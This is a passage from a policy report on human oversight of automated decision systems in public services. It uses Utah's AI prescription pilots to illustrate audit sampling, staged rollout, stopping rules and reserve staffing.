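| Seconds per case | Most approvals take less time than reading the file | The cases are very simple |
| Override rate | Close to zero, or a sudden fall | The software has improved |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve most of them | The file doesn't contain the evidence needed |
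| Age of the oldest case | It keeps rising while the average wait falls | The office is waiting for a document |

The time per case should come from the computer's records, and the auditor should look at how it varies between cases. An average of 108 seconds could come from hundreds of approvals that took five seconds each and a few files left open while the reviewer was away.

The office needs to know what override rate to expect. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the reviewer in the earlier test would change 6.8 per cent of decisions. If the log shows 0.5 per cent, either the software is better than the test suggested or the reviewers have stopped checking. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate any sudden drop in the rate. Senior staff should also investigate repeated overrides of the same kind. If software regularly underestimates the care that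 people with cerebral palsy need, somebody should correct it instead of leaving caseworkers to fix each case.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers have stopped looking. The office adds invented claims containing known mistakes to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. If 1 per cent of the 600 daily cases are planted, the team will see 50 in under two weeks, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 10 per cent. An individual reviewer would need about four months to see 50, so it would be unfair to discipline someone over a bad week. The office should tell reviewers that it plants cases, but not which ones.

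Reviewers can keep up a good pace and an acceptable override rate by putting off the hardest cases. The age of the oldest case shows this when the other measures don't. Nascimento recommends publishing it alongside the median and 90th percentile waits. If 95 people get an answer in a day and five have waited 200 days, the median and the 90th percentile are both one day. He also suggests a 30-day trial on past or parallel cases before launch to find out how many the system would refer. The office would then set a maximum age for any case in the queue, and add staff, change the threshold or pause the automation when a case reaches it.

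## Introducing automation in stages and keeping the ability to stop it

No test before launch will reveal every way a system can fail, so it is safer to begin with close human checking and reduce it as evidence builds up. This also suits a service that is short of staff, because the heaviest checking is temporary. If a doctor needs six minutes to check a case, 250 cases take 25 hours, which a ministry could cover by borrowing a doctor for a week.

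| Stage | What happens | What should permit the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff decide as usual, and nobody sees or acts on the software's output | An expert who doesn't know which decision was the software's finds it at least as good as the staff's |
| Review before | A person checks every output before it takes effect | Even on a pessimistic estimate, harmful errors are below a limit set in advance, in every important group |
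| Review afterwards | Outputs take effect at once, and a person checks each one within days | Errors are still below the limit, and reviewers find them in time to undo the harm |
| Sampling | A person checks a random sample | None; this stage lasts only while the results stay within the limit |

Some systems should never reach the last two stages. If software proposes stopping a family's food ration, a check the following week comes too late.

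### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's AI office can temporarily waive particular state rules for a company to find out whether its product is safe and useful. Doctronic's prescription renewal service was the office's first clinical pilot. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company argues that all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas short of primary care doctors. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer a chatbot's questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The software then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

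Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its software writes first prescriptions. HealthDay (2026) reports that the service opened in October 2026 and covers eight acne creams and gels. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300. A third company, Legion Health, also renews prescriptions.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
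| Reviewed before release | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 400 patients |
| Reviewed after that | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with doctors needed to leave the first stage | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's first stage was originally much shorter. Doctors were to review 250 patients in total for a list of about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 patients for each group of medicines, and the office must still approve the move to the next stage.

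### What the first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results from Doctronic's first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing about 720 and passed 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations, or 91 per cent. In the other 65 cases they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They also thought the software had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 cases it passed on.

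An agreement rate of 91 per cent would not have been enough for Legion or Nolla to move to the next stage. The 65 cases are not all errors, because a doctor can want a blood test without finding the renewal dangerous. But without a doctor's review beforehand, all 65 prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy.

The 91 per cent figure could also overstate the software's reliability. The doctors were reviewing the software's recommendations, which may have swayed them, and they relied on the information it had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the doctor and the software could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record, which could reveal the ulcer.

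Running the system silently would have dealt with the first problem, because doctors would have decided without seeing its recommendation. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Scripps News that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic had a study of 500 telehealth visits in which its treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. But the visits were for urgent care rather than renewals, the company's own scientists wrote the study, and nobody had independently reviewed it.

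About three months after the launch, the Utah Department of Commerce said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. Measuring safety first makes sense, but before the state accepts the extra risk of reducing review, it should know whether patients are more likely to get their medicine.

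### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed an ulcer.

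The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the pilot that month, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later stages, when patients will get their pills before a doctor reviews the case, or without any doctor reviewing it.

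A better reply in Doctronic's proposal is that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the board is comparing the software with a careful reassessment that many patients never get. The state could check this by having independent doctors judge a sample of ordinary renewals by the same standard applied to Doctronic's.

The objection had some effect. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate for headaches. The board set up a working group that now meets regularly with the AI office. Nolla met with the board before its pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

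### Permission that could be withdrawn

A state can't set aside federal law, and in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, the law professor Sara Gerke argues that Doctronic's pilot might break it. If the software is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would typically have to authorise it, even for a pilot. Federal law also requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to authorise a refill, which Gerke takes to mean a human.

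Utah's AI office replies that its agreements affect only state rules, and that every refill carries the name of a licensed doctor, who approves it directly or through a protocol. A court might have to decide whether approving a protocol counts as authorising each refill. The FDA has not intervened in the pilot so far, but it still could, and the service might then have to stop even if it was working well.

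### What 100 or 250 cases can prove

Suppose doctors check n randomly chosen cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce it at least 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 250 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1.2 per cent, and after 100 it could be 3 per cent. Doctors need to check 149 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error when 2 per cent of outputs are wrong. Nolla's first stage is too short for that, but its next 400 patients would be enough.

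The pilots also allow some disagreement, which weakens the guarantee. Nolla could pass with five disagreements in 100 cases, and the true rate might then be as high as 10 per cent. Legion could pass with four in 250, with a true rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. Such standards may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but they would be much too loose for blood thinners.

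A supplier that fails should have to show what it has changed before trying again with the next 250 cases. If the true disagreement rate were 3 per cent, software would pass Legion's first test by luck about 13 per cent of the time, and would have an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

An average across a class of drugs can also hide a dangerous one. Doctronic's original list put flecainide in the same class as common cholesterol medicines. If a drug makes up 2 per cent of the renewals in its class, doctors will see it only about five times in 250 renewals.

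Nolla must also miss no "hard stops", the rules that block patients such as pregnant women. If only three of the first 100 patients should trigger one, catching all three proves very little, because software that misses 63 per cent of such patients would still catch all three one time in 20. Testers can get stronger evidence cheaply by using invented patients. If the software blocks all 59 out of 59 who should be blocked, it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of patients like them.

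Detecting rare severe harms takes far more cases. If one prescription renewal in 10,000 causes a severe bleed, a review of 1,250 patients has only a 12 per cent chance of including one. A 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 patients. Even then, a doctor who checks the prescription on the day it goes out can't see a bleed that happens six weeks later.

Looking for the mistakes that lead to such harm is more practical. If one missed drug interaction in 100 causes a severe bleed, the missed interactions occur in one renewal in 100, and 299 cases would probably reveal at least one. It is safer to leave the most dangerous drugs off the list, as Utah eventually did with flecainide. That decision required a doctor's judgement about what could go wrong, which a sample of 250 could not have replaced.

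### Monitoring after launch

The number of cases in an audit sample mainly determines how much it can reveal, so a percentage alone is a poor way to set its size. If Nolla's software wrote 300 prescriptions a month, a 10 per cent sample would contain 30, and doctors would need five months to check 149. A contract should set a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage.

A random sample can also miss faults that affect a small group, such as the applicants in the earlier example who use a minority language. If one Doctronic patient in ten uses Spanish, a sample of 149 will include only about 15 Spanish speakers. Auditors would need to sample 149 Spanish speakers to have the same chance of detecting a 2 per cent error rate among them.

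When auditors deliberately check more cases from a small group, they have to weight the results:

overall error rate = sum of (each group's share of all cases × its error rate)

If the error rate is 1 per cent for the 90 per cent of patients who use English and 6 per cent for the rest, the overall rate is 1.5 per cent. A simple average of the two rates would give 3.5 per cent.

People who get nothing from an automated service also need following up. Under Doctronic's proposal, patients whom the software can't identify receive an email address for technical support, and they may never appear in the accuracy figures. Somebody should phone a random sample of them, and of people who gave up partway through, to ask whether they got their medicine. The equivalent in tuberculosis screening is to test some of the people the software cleared, and in welfare it is to visit some of the people the software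 refused.

Incident reports are useful but incomplete. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell the company. If five patients came to serious harm and each case had a one in ten chance of being reported, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the state heard of none of them. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours, and it is more likely to learn of them because it contacts patients every week. A ministry could phone a sample of patients a month after their prescriptions, or ask hospitals to record whether software issued the prescription.

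The evidence from each stage applies only to the version of the software and the patients that doctors checked. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and says that patients' outcomes will feed back into the AI's training, so by the last stage the software may be quite different from the version that passed the first. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. The patients can change too. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, though the pilot admits only adults.

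Sending every small update back to the first stage would discourage suppliers from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise is to run each new version on a fixed set of old cases, including the invented ones, and have a person examine every decision that changes. If many decisions change, or if the service admits a new group or drug, the affected cases should go back to silent running or to review before release.

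The auditors also need a way to get faults fixed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who watch overall performance and can redesign the system, and people who enforce regulations and contracts. A nurse who keeps finding the same error needs to know who can correct its cause.

### Writing the stopping rules

Officials should write the stopping rules before launch, because a minister who has announced a successful system will be reluctant to stop it. Each rule should state what is measured, the limit that triggers a stop, and the evidence required to restart. It should also name a person who can stop the system without asking the supplier.

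Utah's rules for stopping automation vary in strength. In the pilots where software starts new treatment, the system must return to full human review immediately after a severe adverse event or critical failure. Doctronic's original agreement is vaguer, listing benchmarks such as agreement with doctors but setting no pass marks. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for a plan and end the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The state can also end the agreement at any time for any reason, but officials still have to decide under pressure when to do so.

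Here is an example for a service that accepts an error rate of 2 per cent and checks 150 random cases a month.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One severe harm that the software may have caused | Review every similar case before release, starting that day |
| 8 or more errors in one month's sample | Return to review before release |
| 30 or more errors in the last six months' samples | Return to review before release |
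| Nobody completed the sample on time | Treat the month as a failure |

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the monthly limit would cause a false alarm about once in seven and a half years. If the rate rose to 8 per cent, the chance of an alarm in the first month would be 92 per cent. If it rose only to 4 per cent, the chance would be about 25 per cent in any month, which is why the example includes a six-month limit. The six-month limit would catch a lasting rise to 4 per cent more than 85 per cent of the time once all six samples had been taken after the rise. Neither limit replaces a daily check for sudden faults, because a fault found after a month can already have caused thousands of wrong decisions.

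Stopping an automated system can be more dangerous than keeping it running. If X-ray software that used to find 90 per cent of people with tuberculosis now finds 75 per cent, a clinic with no other way to screen would find even fewer if it switched the software off. The clinic should instead lower the score at which the software flags an X-ray, or send everyone with a cough for a sputum test, while somebody investigates. An agency can immediately stop a system that issues debt notices, because delaying them harms hardly anyone.

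### Who does the work when the system stops

Stopping an automated system is harder once the staff who used to do the work have gone. Suppose 12 nurses each handled 50 renewal requests a day. After automation, the ministry keeps three and moves the others to wards. If the software stops, 600 requests still arrive each day but the three nurses can handle only 150, so after ten working days 4,500 people are waiting. A rule that returns every case to human review would create much the same backlog.

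The ministry therefore needs to decide in advance which cases can wait. If a quarter of the requests are urgent, the three nurses can keep up with those. Where the law allows, a pharmacist could give the other patients a small extra supply of their existing medicine. A welfare office could keep paying current benefits while its remaining staff handle new claims from people with no income. Returning to an earlier version of the software may also help if the fault is new and the supplier has kept that version.

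People who rely on software may lose the skill to work without it, so the remaining staff need practice. Each of the three nurses could decide 20 randomly chosen cases a week without seeing the software's output, which would produce about 240 independent decisions a month. Auditors could compare these with the software's decisions, so the same work would serve the audit and help staff stay able to work without the software. The ministry should also switch the system off for a day once or twice a year to see how many urgent cases the staff complete.

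Utah can manage with a weaker plan because its doctors and pharmacies still handle ordinary renewals. Patients also have some time to find a doctor, since each renewal lasts 30 to 90 days. But either Doctronic or the state can end the agreement at any time, and the termination clause doesn't name anyone to take over Doctronic's patients. The agreement also exempts the software from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and giving patients access to them. Although the company must log the software's decisions, a patient's next doctor might not know what the patient had told the chatbot.

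A ministry with fewer doctors to fall back on should put these terms in the contract:

- The ministry can pause the system immediately, without a penalty or a minimum fee, so that it isn't paying for idle software and extra staff at once.
- The supplier must give at least as much notice before leaving as the ministry would need to hire and train replacements.
- The supplier hands over unfinished cases and past decisions within a day, in a form that staff can read without its software.
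- The supplier announces every update in advance and keeps the previous version ready to use.
- Part of the savings from automation pays for the reserve staff, and the ministry can't spend that money on anything else.

Keeping reserve staff will be the hardest of these measures to defend, because in a good year they will seem to have nothing urgent to do. But they can carry out the audits, phone the people who got nothing and hear appeals. If the ministry can't afford that many people, it should automate only work that could stop for a month without serious harm, or work that nobody was doing before.
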